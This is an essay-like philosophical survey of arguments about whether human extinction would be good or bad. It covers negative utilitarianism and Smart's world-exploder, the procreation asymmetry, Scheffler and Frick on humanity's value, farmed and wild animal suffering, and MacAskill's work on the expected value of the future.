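All these formulas give a unit of wellbeing the same weight whoever receives it. Prioritarians give more weight to gains and losses for people who are worse off. Instead of adding up each life's wellbeing, *u*, they add up *f*(*u*), where *f* rises less steeply as wellbeing increases. One such function leaves a life at +5 unchanged, raises +1 to about 1.3 and lowers −10 to −30. The hundred lives then come to about +400, so the verdict stays the same. Prioritarianism makes the future look worse than the total view does, but it favours extinction in this example only if the extra weight on misery is very large, with each miserable life counting for about −230.

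Equality seems to provide a stronger argument for extinction. If inequality is bad in itself, and we measure it by adding up the differences between every pair of people, the new generation adds 5,756 units of inequality among its own members, while having no new generation adds none. Arrhenius replies that equality might be good, and not just the absence of something bad. In the example, 916 pairs are unequal but 4,034 are equal, so the new generation could also count as a gain for equality. Mogensen finds the assumptions behind the argument for extinction credible. But egalitarians generally accept that other values can outweigh equality, and it would be strange to care so much about differences between people that one preferred there to be no people.

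### Suffering and the world-exploder

A negative utilitarian counts the suffering in good lives too, not only the −20 from the two miserable lives. Suppose each of the 98 people above zero undergoes three units of suffering, outweighed by their happiness, and the two miserable people have no happiness. The total is then 294 + 20 = 314 units of suffering, most of it in lives that people would be glad to have.

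The philosopher Karl Popper proposed "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" as a better aim than the greatest happiness. In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), R. N. Smart replied by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism would make it the ruler's duty. Smart thought we would surely regard using it as wicked. He noted that the theory has the same problem with ordinary murder, since a person's future illnesses and toothaches usually involve more suffering than a quick death.

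Popper's defenders could say that his other principles, including resistance to tyranny, would forbid the ruler to act. Smart answered that someone who took the reduction of suffering seriously would have to override them. His brother, J. J. C. Smart, later wrote in *Negative utilitarianism* that a charitable reader should not take Popper to be a negative utilitarian in this sense. Mogensen notes that Popper later disowned that reading.

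Smart first describes a weapon that kills only humans, which leaves a gap in the argument. Negative utilitarians care about all suffering, so they cannot welcome human extinction without knowing what would happen to other animals. If animals suffered more without us, total suffering might rise. To be sure of reducing it, the ruler would have to end all life that can suffer. Smart seems to have this in mind by the end, where he calls the ruler a "world-exploder" and the saviour of the animals as well as of mankind.

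The objection also assumes that negative utilitarianism is a complete guide to action. Someone who accepts it only as a theory of value must think that an exploded world would be better than ours, but need not think that anyone is permitted to explode ours.

#### Whether other utilitarians do better

Knutsson (2019) argues in *The World Destruction Argument* that even if negative utilitarianism can recommend killing everyone, this is no reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering. A traditional utilitarian would have to approve of painlessly killing the hundred people in our example if they were replaced with others whose wellbeing came to 439. This would hold even if the original population lived in a paradise without any suffering, provided that the replacements were slightly happier in total.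 The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a similar argument in 1984, but Knutsson observes that the academic literature has barely mentioned it since.

He also argues that the traditional utilitarian's killing would be harder to excuse. We already accept some killing to prevent harm, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots an attacker, but making happier beings does not seem a good enough reason to kill. However, the vet acts for the animal's sake, and the attacker threatens others. Most of the ruler's victims would be neither in unbearable pain nor dangerous, so these examples do little to excuse killing them.

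Knutsson is more convincing when he claims only that the two theories have similar problems. If the ruler's act is wicked because it kills people who want to live, then both theories leave out what matters, because neither includes a basic rule against killing. Some utilitarians reply that people do more good in practice if they follow ordinary moral rules instead of calculating. As Knutsson says, negative utilitarians can give the same reply, and it doesn't help either side much, since both theories would still make the killing right whenever it had the best results.

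The two theories still differ in Smart's original case, where nobody is waiting to take humanity's place and the future may be very happy. Traditional utilitarians would then condemn the use of the weapon, while negative utilitarians would approve of it even in a near-paradise where people suffered only briefly and mildly. One can think that a theory should condemn the killing in this case even if Knutsson is right that there is no clear way to count the possible situations in which each theory recommends killing.

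Knutsson himself ignores happiness because he doesn't believe in it. He says his best moments have felt like relief, or like excitement with no positive quality, and that he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral. This resembles Schopenhauer's view that pleasure is only the removal of pain. Knutsson does not claim that people who report positive experiences are mistaken, and he suspects the disagreement is partly about how to label experiences. If so, his testimony gives those people no reason to stop counting the experiences they call joy.

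A more moderate position is that happiness can outweigh all but the most extreme suffering. Mogensen has objected that this view makes extinction desirable. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies in *Comments on the weight of suffering* that the view is only one part of a theory of value and could be combined with other principles that favour survival. That is correct, but those principles would need to be very strong to compete with suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh. The Center also says that one may reasonably deny that extinction is bad, especially if it happens because people choose not to have children.

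### The procreation asymmetry

Many people who reject negative utilitarianism accept a weaker idea, the procreation asymmetry, which holds that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life does not make it better. This too seems to favour extinction. The philosopher Nils Holtug imagines the last inhabitants of the earth deciding whether to have children. Some of their descendants would surely be miserable, which counts against having children, and the happiness of the other descendants would not offset this. In the 100-person example, this reasoning gives −20.

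The inference relies on the decomposition principle, according to which adding something neutral can never make up for something bad. That principle also caused difficulties for Benatar, and whether it holds depends on what we mean by calling a happy life neutral.

Broome showed that calling an extra life "neutral" cannot mean that the world is exactly as good with it as without it. Suppose Afryea exists with a wellbeing of 5, and we could add Beom-seok at either 5 or 6. If both additions left the world exactly as good as before, the two resulting worlds would be equally good. But 6 is better for Beom-seok and worse for nobody, so that world is better. "Neutral" must therefore mean, more loosely, that the world with the extra life is neither better nor worse than the world without it, nor exactly as good.

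This looser neutrality has a surprising consequence, as one of Mogensen's tables shows.

| | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

The unequal pair is not worse than Afryea alone, because it only adds a life worth living. The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, because the same people have more wellbeing in total and share it equally. So the equal pair is not worse than Afryea alone, even though Afryea loses a unit of wellbeing, which is bad, and adding Beom-seok is supposedly only neutral. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because the neutral addition can cancel out something bad.

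It can swallow up a bad life as well. In another of Mogensen's cases, two people might join Afryea.

| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One bad life, one good life | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Adding two modest lives to Afryea's does not make the world worse. The last outcome seems better than the one with those two lives added, because Csaba gains four units and Beom-seok loses only two. So the last outcome is not worse than Afryea existing alone, even though it contains a life worse than nothing.

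The same reasoning applies to the 100-person example. If all 100 people had lives at +1, then according to the asymmetry, this would not be worse than nobody being born. Compared with that case, the actual mix leaves ninety people four units better off, eight the same, and two eleven units worse off. If that is an improvement, the mixed generation is not worse than no generation, and the asymmetry gives us no reason to prefer extinction. Someone who thinks that no number of moderate gains could justify making two people miserable will deny that it is an improvement, but that claim about how to weigh misery is not part of the asymmetry.

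Unfortunately for anyone who hopes to defend survival this way, neutral lives can also swallow up good things.

| | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| Afryea alone | 5 | never exists |
| Better for Afryea | 6 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 5 | 5 |

The equal pair is better than the middle outcome, but it is not better than Afryea alone, because it only adds a happy life. So the middle outcome cannot be better than Afryea alone, even though Afryea gains a unit of wellbeing and nobody is miserable. The argument would still work if Afryea's wellbeing in the middle outcome were almost 9, since the equal pair would still have the higher total.

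This matters because people who accept the asymmetry often have other reasons for wanting humanity to survive, such as the survival of art and science. If adding happy people can cancel such benefits, we may be unable to say that survival is better overall. The result is even less welcome if Afryea is already alive and a catastrophe would both harm her and prevent Beom-seok's birth. The world without the catastrophe would then not be better, even though she would be much better off in it. We could still object that the catastrophe wrongs her, but most people would also want to say that it makes things worse.

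Johann Frick, a philosopher who defends the asymmetry, tries to avoid some of these results by making the ranking of two outcomes depend on which other outcomes are available. On his later view, if the only options are Afryea alone at 5 and the pair at 4 each, the pair is worse. The unequal pair is unacceptable only when people could have chosen the equal one, because choosing the unequal pair would then be unjust to Beom-seok. Mogensen objects that these outcomes might arise naturally, without anyone choosing them, and that it is hard to see why their ranking should change for that reason.

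Broome drew the opposite lesson and gave up neutrality. He argued that people find it attractive partly because it seems to let us ignore changes in population when we decide what to do. But if extra lives can cancel other goods and harms, we can't ignore them. This is a serious problem, but the alternatives have serious problems too. The total view leads to the repugnant conclusion, and a critical level again allows that many decent lives can make the world worse.

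### Later generations and the value of present lives

These difficulties make it natural to look for reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on adding happy lives. Samuel Scheffler gave one in his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), where "afterlife" means the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that a disaster will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. In another version, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone is infertile, but nobody dies early.

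According to the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike*, Scheffler predicts that we would react with "profound dismay" and that many of our projects would no longer seem worthwhile. This is most plausible for medical research, political reform and environmental protection, since their benefits come largely in the future. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* explains that he thinks the effect might extend to art, philosophy and even the pleasures of food and sex. He infers that, in a sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. We all know we will die and still care about things, but he thinks we might not if we knew that everyone else was about to disappear.

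The wider claim is doubtful. The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, thought that people could go on valuing many things for their own sake. A cellist might still love playing with her friends, even if it made no sense to start a music school. People could perhaps find enough such activities to live well, and still think it sad that nobody would come after them. We also know that humanity will end eventually, and this doesn't seem to trouble most people much. Scheffler expects only the prospect of an imminent end to undermine our projects.

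Even so, he has identified a way extinction could be bad for people already alive that doesn't rely on any theory about the value of creating people. In a later chapter, *Attachment and Axiology*, he contrasts this approach with the search for a formula that ranks populations. His reasons begin with things we already value and our wish to see them continue, so they will seem weak to someone who has no such attachments. They also may not apply if the last generation is content to be the last.

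The philosopher Toby Handfield thinks attachments like these will give the last few generations their main reasons to carry on. He argues that impartial reasons, which don't depend on anyone's particular attachments, will probably come to favour ending the species sooner. Our descendants might then face a tragic conflict between what they owe to the people and projects they love and what would be best overall.

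Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020) that even a unanimous decision to die out would wrong the people who gave up their lives, health or comfort for the sake of posterity, because extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. This may be true of someone who worked for the distant future, but most sacrifices have already achieved a good deal. A soldier who died to free his country has benefited every generation since, and it isn't clear that people owe it to him to keep having children forever.

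### Preserving humanity for its own sake

G. A. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher, defended a conservative attitude towards valuable things. He thought we have reason to keep something valuable even when we could replace it with something more valuable. For example, we don't think a fine old painting should be discarded whenever a more beautiful one could take its place. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, applies a similar idea to our species. He thinks humanity is valuable in itself because of its unusual capacities for thought, feeling and morality, and that the right response to this value includes wanting humanity to continue.

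This fits the way many people think better than the total view does. They want humans to exist in a thousand years, but not as many as the planet can support. Frick also says that we have reason to ensure that humanity flourishes, "not that humanity grimly soldiers on".

A theory of this kind gives much less reason to object to a population that shrinks without disappearing. If every two adults had 1.5 children, each generation would be three quarters the size of the last, and 8 billion people would become about 450 million in ten generations. Humanity would still exist, with its capacities intact. *After the Spike* (2025), by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, argues that low birth rates will lead to global depopulation after a peak later this century, that this would be a great loss, and that it would be better for the population to stabilise. One reason it gives is that larger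 populations produce more of the ideas that improve everyone's lives. Another is that it is good for more people to have good lives. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry can accept the first reason but not the second.

Mogensen raises a difficulty for conserving humanity that comes from Cohen's own view. Cohen wanted to conserve things that are valuable on the whole, not things like unjust institutions with a few attractive features. Humanity has produced great cruelty as well as great art. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a special tragedy if humankind ended. That seems unfair to people who had no part in the crime, but anyone who wants to preserve humanity for its excellence has to explain why its record of evil doesn't count against it. Our destruction of other species, which a conservative should also want to preserve, makes this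 harder.

It's also unclear what we would be preserving. The philosopher Finneron-Burns observes in *'Humanity'* that people seldom use the word to mean just all living humans. They treat humanity as something like a corporate body that exists independently of its members, and they often define it by what they value about it. If humanity means a tradition of rational and moral life, it might continue through nonhuman successors but would not continue through a human population that had lost the tradition.

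On a related view, excellence in art, science and other pursuits is valuable. Thomas Hurka, who has developed this view in detail, thinks it more plausible to average achievements than to add them up. Adding them up would seem to favour survival, since achievements don't have negative value, but lesser achievements can lower an average. Mogensen suggests that Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement overall if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. If the same is true of humanity, and our descendants live comfortably but achieve less than their ancestors, it might be better by this standard for our history to end earlier.

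#### How much humanity's own value could weigh

Fanciullo argues against any view on which humanity's survival has value beyond the wellbeing of its members. Defenders of such views admit that this additional value has limits, since they do not want humanity to continue if everyone would be miserable, and Fanciullo asks where those limits are.

He imagines two futures that last indefinitely. In the first, every life is barely worth living, and he thinks everyone should prefer this future to extinction. In the second, every life is barely *not* worth living, and he expects defenders of humanity's additional value to agree that extinction would be better. Making one life at a time slightly worse turns the first future into the second. Halfway through, the good and bad lives balance, so if humanity has any value of its own, survival must then be better than extinction. Now we make one more life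 slightly bad.

If this single change makes extinction better, then humanity's special value is worth no more than the difference between one person's barely good life and one person's barely bad life, which is much less than its defenders seem to have in mind. If survival is still better, then the bad lives must outweigh humanity's value at some later point, and Fanciullo sees no principled way to say where. He considers the reply that the two outcomes are only roughly comparable, much as neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. But he thinks the same problem remains, since there must still be a point at which survival stops being roughly comparable to extinction and becomes worse.

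He prefers the view that only the wellbeing of future people matters, which gives a clear answer at every step. On this view, survival is better if their total wellbeing is positive and worse if it is negative.

The argument shows that defenders of humanity's value should say roughly how much weight it has. But requiring an exact and principled cut-off seems too demanding. A museum might refuse to sell a painting to pay for a few hot lunches but agree to sell it to prevent a famine, without knowing exactly how many hungry people it would take to justify the sale. This doesn't show that the painting has no value. The total view gives sharper answers in Fanciullo's example mainly because he has told us which lives are just above zero and which are just below. For real people, we would have to judge where zero is and how much one person's misery weighs against another's happiness, and these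 judgements are hardly more exact.

### Counting only existing people

Finneron-Burns reaches a much more permissive conclusion in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), which asks what would make it wrong to cause extinction. She uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two are valid objections.

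A contractualist needs somebody on whose behalf to object. People who never exist have no complaint about not existing, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself anyone's complaint. On this account, a violent extinction would be terribly wrong because of what it did to its victims, but a voluntary one that caused nobody pain or distress might not be wrong at all. If Scheffler is right about how people would react to the approaching end, even a voluntary extinction would be difficult to bring about without distress, so his argument would also give contractualists a reason to oppose it.

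Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that Finneron-Burns and Frick both wrongly assume that merely possible people have no claims of this sort. Parfit's suggestion that a life can be good for someone, even though never existing would not have been worse for them, gives this objection some support. If existence is a benefit, perhaps we have some reason to provide it. But withholding an ordinary benefit leaves someone without it, and it is hard to identify any such person when no one is conceived. A contractualist can therefore accept Parfit's view of benefits and still deny that anyone has a complaint.

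Finneron-Burns's conclusion concerns only what people owe one another, so someone can accept it and still think that extinction would be a great loss.

The table below applies the main views to the 100-person example. In voluntary extinction, everyone freely chooses to have no children and nobody suffers as a result. Violent extinction kills people who would have lived on. "Better" and "worse" compare the outcome with survival, and "wrong" describes the act.

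| View | Painless voluntary extinction | Violent extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, which Fanciullo prefers | Worse by 438 | Worse by more, since the victims also lose wellbeing |
| Critical-level view, threshold 2 | Worse by 238 | Worse by more |
| Critical-level view, threshold 4.5 | Better by 12 | Worse if the victims lose more than 12 |
| Average view | Worse only if the average so far is below 4.38 | Less good than the voluntary kind, because it lowers the average |
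| Negative utilitarianism | Better, unless animals suffer more as a result | Better if it prevents more suffering than it causes |
| Procreation asymmetry with greedy neutrality | Neither better nor worse | Worse than the voluntary kind, but perhaps not worse than survival |
| Scheffler on present projects | A loss to people who want what they value to continue | The same loss, as well as the deaths |
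| Frick on humanity's own value | Bad, unless future lives would be very bad | Bad for the same reason, as well as the deaths |
| Kaczmarek and Beard on past sacrifices | Wrongs past people | Wrongs past people and the victims |
| Finneron-Burns | Not wrong | Wrong because of the harm to the victims |

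## Harm to animals and the expected quality of the future

In the example of the hundred lives, we are told how well each life would go, and only human lives are counted. But nobody knows how well later generations will live, and humans have an enormous effect on other animals. Two people who both accept the total view can therefore disagree about extinction because they have different beliefs about the lives of animals such as chickens, or about how well people will live in the distant future.

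### Todd May and Paul Taylor

In *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?*, the American philosopher Todd May (2018) argues that human extinction would be a tragedy but might also be a good thing. He means tragedy in the sense of plays like *King Lear*, in which someone does serious wrong and still has our sympathy. In his view, humanity wrongs other animals by changing the climate, taking over their habitats and breeding vast numbers of them for miserable lives in factory farms. It has our sympathy because it also brings reason, art and science into the world, and these would disappear with it.

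To weigh great art against animal suffering, May asks how many people it would be right to sacrifice to save Shakespeare's works. He thinks one innocent person would be too many. If there were a bomb in the Louvre, few of us would rescue the art before several visitors. He argues that if great art isn't worth a handful of human lives, it can't make up for the suffering of so many animals, unless there is a profound moral gap between them and us.

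The Shakespeare case is weaker than it looks because many people would refuse to sacrifice anyone for any benefit, however much they valued it. The Louvre case avoids this problem because the rescuers don't kill anyone. But both cases weigh art against lives, and humanity's end would mostly prevent lives. On the total view, the happiness of billions of people counts as well as their plays and paintings. May considers happiness in his later book, *Should We Go Extinct?* (2024). In a summary of it, *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, he says that most people's lives contain more happiness than unhappiness, and that humans can take pleasure in things other animals probably can't, such as a finished project. He still thinks the harm may be greater.

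Like Benatar, May has in mind an extinction in which people stop having children, not one in which anyone is killed. In an essay for Literary Hub, he stresses that he is claiming only that such an extinction might be better.

The environmental philosopher Paul Taylor was less hesitant in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He said that if humans disappeared, the destruction of habitats would stop, the forests would recover and the oceans would slowly become clean. From the standpoint of the Earth's whole community of life, he wrote, our end would "most likely be greeted with a hearty 'Good riddance!'"

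Taylor's reasons are different from May's. He thinks every living organism has inherent worth, whether or not it can feel anything, so for him a restored forest is a gain even if the animals in it are miserable. But he gives humans the same worth as other organisms, so even if human extinction would be good for the rest of the community of life, it might not be best overall.

### How much a chicken counts

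Factory farming did not exist in 1900. According to *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, factory farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year by 2025, and about 200 million chickens were killed each day. These figures exclude farmed fish, which are probably more numerous.

In the United States alone, May counts about 8 billion chickens, 130 million pigs and 32 million cattle a year. That is roughly 24 chickens, a third of a pig and a tenth of a cow for each American. (May's summary says a whole cow, but that doesn't fit his own total.)

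May quotes an animal welfare group as saying that farms take piglets from their mothers after three or four weeks, crowd them into pens with concrete floors and often castrate the males without anaesthetic. More than a million pigs a year die on the way to slaughter. The *End Notes* to *What We Owe The Future*, a 2022 book by the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, report that American slaughterhouses scalded 440,000 chickens alive in 2019. This is horrible, but it happened to only about one bird in 20,000, so whether chickens' lives are bad depends much more on how they ordinarily live. The notes mention the economist Bailey Norwood, one of the few experts who think that most chickens raised for meat have lives worth living. His co-author, Jayson Lusk, disagrees.

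Even if these lives are bad, we need to know how much they count. Mogensen distinguishes the view that equally intense pains matter equally, whether a mouse or a human feels them, from the view that moral status comes in degrees and the human's pain matters more. We also need to know how intense a chicken's feelings are.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, or about nine a year for every person alive. A chicken raised for meat typically lives about six weeks, so there is about one year of chicken life for each year of human life. Suppose the human year is worth +5 and the chicken year is worth −10, before any discount because the life is a chicken's.

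| Weight given to the chicken | Human year | Chicken year | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a human | +5 | −10 | −5 |
| One half | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| One tenth | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| One four-hundredth | +5 | −0.025 | +4.975 |

The last row uses the ratio of neurons in a chicken's brain (around 200 million) to those in a human brain (around 86 billion). MacAskill considers weighting animals by neuron count, but only for vertebrates. He admits in his notes that if we included invertebrates and simply counted neurons, we should care only about nematodes (tiny worms). This is a good reason not to trust the method much.

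Including pigs, laying hens and fish would make all the sums worse. Even so, someone could accept everything May says about farms and reject his conclusion by giving animals a low enough weight. They would have to defend that weight, and it isn't obvious how. Chickens are less intelligent than humans, but that doesn't show that a broken leg hurts them less.

In *Better for Us if You Leave Now*, his Daily Philosophy review of May's book, Ian James Kidd suggests avoiding such calculations altogether. He follows the philosopher David E. Cooper, who condemns humanity by describing how cruelty, greed and other failings pervade ordinary life. Kidd is right that we can condemn cruelty without weighing it against anything. But the claim that the world would be better without us is a comparison, and a list of failings does not establish it.

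### Wild animals

Wild animals greatly outnumber farmed ones. If humans died out, farms and cities would return to forest and grassland, and there would probably be more wild animals. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what their lives are like.

There are reasons to fear that many of these lives are bad. Most fish and insects produce huge numbers of young, nearly all of which die soon after hatching. Some people also argue that evolution would make pain stronger than pleasure, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in an instant but can rarely gain as much at once. A 1995 model by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng seemed to show that suffering must exceed enjoyment in nature, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff found a mistake in it, and the corrected model does not settle which is greater. We also don't know which of the animals that die young can feel anything.

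Suppose that without humans there would be a trillion more wild animals alive at any time, each with a life worth +0.1 a year on the scale used above. Our presence would then eliminate 100 billion units of value a year, far more than the 40 billion that 8 billion people enjoy at +5 each. If the animals' lives were worth −0.1, our presence would instead prevent 100 billion units of misery a year, and the habitat destruction that May and Taylor deplore would be the most valuable thing we do.

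Although the figures are invented, they illustrate a real problem. There are so many animals that a tiny change in the assumed quality of their lives can reverse the conclusion about whether humanity's survival is good. The conclusion also depends on the theory of value. MacAskill points out in his notes that on a critical-level view, the existence of most wild animals would probably count as bad even if their lives were slightly better than nothing.

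### Whether people could put things right

Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018) replied to May that if the trouble is that humans are destroying the world, they could just stop. The philosophy blog Delight Springs (2026) suggests that we owe it to the future of life to stay and clean up our mess. Kidd raises the same possibility but observes that people have so far been keener to cause damage than to repair it.

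May largely agrees that reform is possible. He would cut back factory farming and combine this with policies against poverty, because poor people rely on cheap meat. He would slow deforestation by giving women better access to education and jobs, which tends to reduce population growth. According to Kidd, May also has some sympathy for a much smaller human population, though it might grow again. May concludes that if we can't find a less harmful way to live, the world might be better off without us.

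These reforms would make a large difference, but not all of them would make human survival better for animals than extinction. Closing factory farms would remove a harm that extinction would also remove. Survival would then be no worse than extinction for farmed animals, and the value of human lives could decide which is better overall. For survival to be better for animals, people would have to do something for them that would not happen if humans were gone.

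Humanity's survival might benefit animals mainly by letting people help those in the wild. No other species could vaccinate them against painful diseases or limit their numbers through contraception instead of starvation. If life in the wild is mostly bad, human extinction would leave it that way for hundreds of millions of years.

This point is important, but it shows only what people could do. Few people now care much about the suffering of wild fish, and clumsy attempts to help might easily make things worse. People might also take farming or wildlife to other planets. Whether humanity's survival would be good for animals in the long run therefore depends heavily on what later generations care about.

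### Whether the future will be good

Parfit ended *On What Matters* (2011) by asking whether human history as a whole will have been worth it. He was inclined to think the past had been, at least in the sense that it contained more happiness than suffering. He was more hopeful about the future. In his paper on future people, he wrote that the bleak view of life was "fairly plausible" in earlier centuries, but that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. In the book's third volume, Parfit (2017) added that some of these successors might create worlds that gave everyone, even those who had suffered most, reasons to be glad that the universe exists. He did not think this would justify the past suffering.

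Parfit asks whether history as a whole is worth it, which is a different question from whether humanity should continue. Suppose the past has a value of −100 and the future would have a value of +60. History as a whole would not have been worth it, but stopping now would make it worse. If the past were +100 and the future −60, history would have been worth it but would have gone better if it had ended today. The value of survival depends only on the future, and Parfit mostly said what might happen, which Mogensen remarks is far weaker than saying what will happen.

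In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that as people become richer and more capable, we should expect them to produce much more good than bad. His reason was that people often do good things because they are good, for themselves or for others, but rarely do harm for its own sake. Someone who has a painful operation, for example, accepts the pain in order to be cured. Sadists and murderous tyrants exist, but they are unusual.

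MacAskill applied this to the best possible future, which he calls eutopia, and the worst. He thought the worst future would be worse than eutopia would be good. If it were three times as bad, for example, eutopia would need to be more than three times as likely for the two to balance out as positive. He judged that eutopia is sufficiently more likely, because people have clear reasons to aim for it, whereas it is hard to see why anyone would aim for the worst future. He concluded that the expected value of the future, the average across possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is probably positive.

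However, a great deal of harm is a side effect. Hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer, but people want cheap chicken, and the result is tens of billions of short and probably miserable lives each year. Someone who used MacAskill's argument in 1900 to predict the next century would have been right that most people's lives would improve, but badly wrong about how poultry would fare. Critics also complain that he concentrates on the two extremes and neglects the many possible futures in between, where unintended suffering, including that of wild animals, could easily predominate.

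MacAskill could reply that richer people can afford to get rid of side effects they dislike, for instance by growing meat without animals. That is plausible where people do dislike them. But as Forethought points out, past moral progress often depended on oppressed groups protesting, striking and arguing their case, which chickens can't do. Forethought also worries that people might design digital minds that never complain about being servants, even if their servitude is bad for them. So the history of moral reform gives us less reason for optimism about beings who cannot speak for themselves, and they may turn out to be the majority of all beings.

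### Surviving without flourishing

A future can also be disappointing without being bad. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids any catastrophe, such as extinction, that would leave the future with almost no value. Flourishing is how good we should expect the future to be if humanity does, as a share of the best feasible future.

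For illustration, MacAskill takes Surviving to be 80 per cent and Flourishing to be 10 per cent, which is close to what he believes.

| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| No risk of catastrophe | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Slightly better future | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Best feasible future | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 |

Removing all the risk would gain 0.02, while making the surviving future as good as possible would gain 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing by 2.5 percentage points would gain as much as removing all the risk.

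The low figure for Flourishing is MacAskill's judgement, and he has revised it. In 2022 he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. He also accepts that improving the far future may be much harder than preventing extinction, so he claims only that the two tasks have roughly similar priority.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the share might be so low because the value of a future may be the product of many factors. If there are ten factors and humanity gets 90 per cent of the way on each, it achieves only about 35 per cent of the possible value (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). To achieve half, it would have to average about 93 per cent across the factors, and if any factor were zero, the whole future would be worthless.

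Multiplying makes sense for some factors, such as population and quality of life. If a future has half as many people as it could have, and their lives are half as good, the total view counts it as a quarter as good. Multiplying makes less sense for factors such as art, since a just society that produced no great music would lack something but would hardly be worthless. If we averaged the ten scores instead of multiplying them, the future would get 0.9. So the gloomy result depends on how much the value of each factor is tied to the others, and philosophers disagree about this.

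People might notice and correct their mistakes, but *Convergence and Compromise* argues that they probably won't all come to agree on what is best. People with very different values now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because these help with almost any aim. Once technology can provide nearly anything, a hedonist might want to fill the world with simple bliss, while someone who cares about satisfying desires would want lives full of projects. The essay compares moral reflection to a walk. People who set off from one spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. The essay presents compromise as more promising, with groups that hold different ideals trading so that each gets much of what it wants.

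None of this is a reason to welcome extinction. The best feasible future is by definition one that humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, so a tenth of its value could still be wonderful by present standards, and much better than nothing. But Low Flourishing does make survival somewhat less valuable. MacAskill adds that a world that only just escapes a catastrophe is likely to be badly coordinated, so the futures we save may be worse than average.

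### Futures worse than extinction

The calculation is very different if Flourishing can be negative. People who prioritize preventing suffering point out that survival makes terrible futures possible as well as good ones. A cruel regime might use advanced technology to stay in power forever, factory farming might spread to other planets, or trillions of digital minds might live in misery. They call the possibility of suffering on an astronomical scale an "s-risk". If the expected value of the future is negative, making survival more likely makes the expected outcome worse.

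Much depends on how likely such futures are and how much weight we give to suffering. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things should get four to ten times as much weight as good ones. He expects terrible futures to be rarer than missed opportunities and suspects that making good futures better is usually more important, though he says he is far from certain.

In *Pessimism about the Future*, the philosopher Roger Crisp considers a more extreme view about weight. He imagines an asteroid that will destroy all sentient life and prevent it from ever evolving again. Most people think this would be very bad. But if the asteroid misses, the future will contain billions of hours of agony, and Crisp thinks one could reasonably judge that no amount of happiness would make up for that. He thinks one could reasonably judge the same about even a single hour of torture by electric shock. He claims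 only that this pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or suspending judgement, not that it is true.

One objection is that we can get from a sore fingernail to torture by a series of very small steps. At some step, a slight increase must turn a pain that happiness could outweigh into one that it could not. Crisp replies that we can know that some people are bald without knowing how many hairs it takes not to be. That shows that the boundary could be vague, but the difficulty remains because a tiny difference in pain, unlike a single hair, would matter more than any amount of happiness.

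Crisp's point about ignorance is more persuasive. Most optimists have never been tortured, and even people who have suffered terribly may be unable to recall what it was like. The writer Harriet Martineau, who had a painful tumour, said that a few hours after an attack she could no more imagine the pain than a healthy person could. Optimists may therefore underestimate extreme suffering. But someone in agony is not well placed to judge what years of happiness are worth.

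Crisp's asteroid, like Smart's world-exploder, would end the suffering of animals as well as people, so even this pessimism is not by itself a reason to want only humans to go extinct.

Someone who thinks the future is bad in expectation can also try to change it. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance of a good future worth +100, a 25 per cent chance of one worth nothing, and a 5 per cent chance of a terrible one worth −2,000. The expected value is 70 − 100 = −30, so extinction looks better. If we could cut the chance of the terrible future to 2 per cent and raise the chance of the worthless one to 28 per cent, the expected value would be 70 − 40 = +30. That change could lead someone who cared only about expected value to prefer survival to extinction.

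There are also practical reasons to prefer this course. Trying to end humanity would be monstrous, and a failed attempt might leave a brutal world in which the worst futures were more likely. Nearly everyone would oppose such an attempt, whereas people with many different values can agree to prevent permanent tyranny or protect digital minds from abuse. And if humanity survives, a wiser generation could still choose to end it by having no children.

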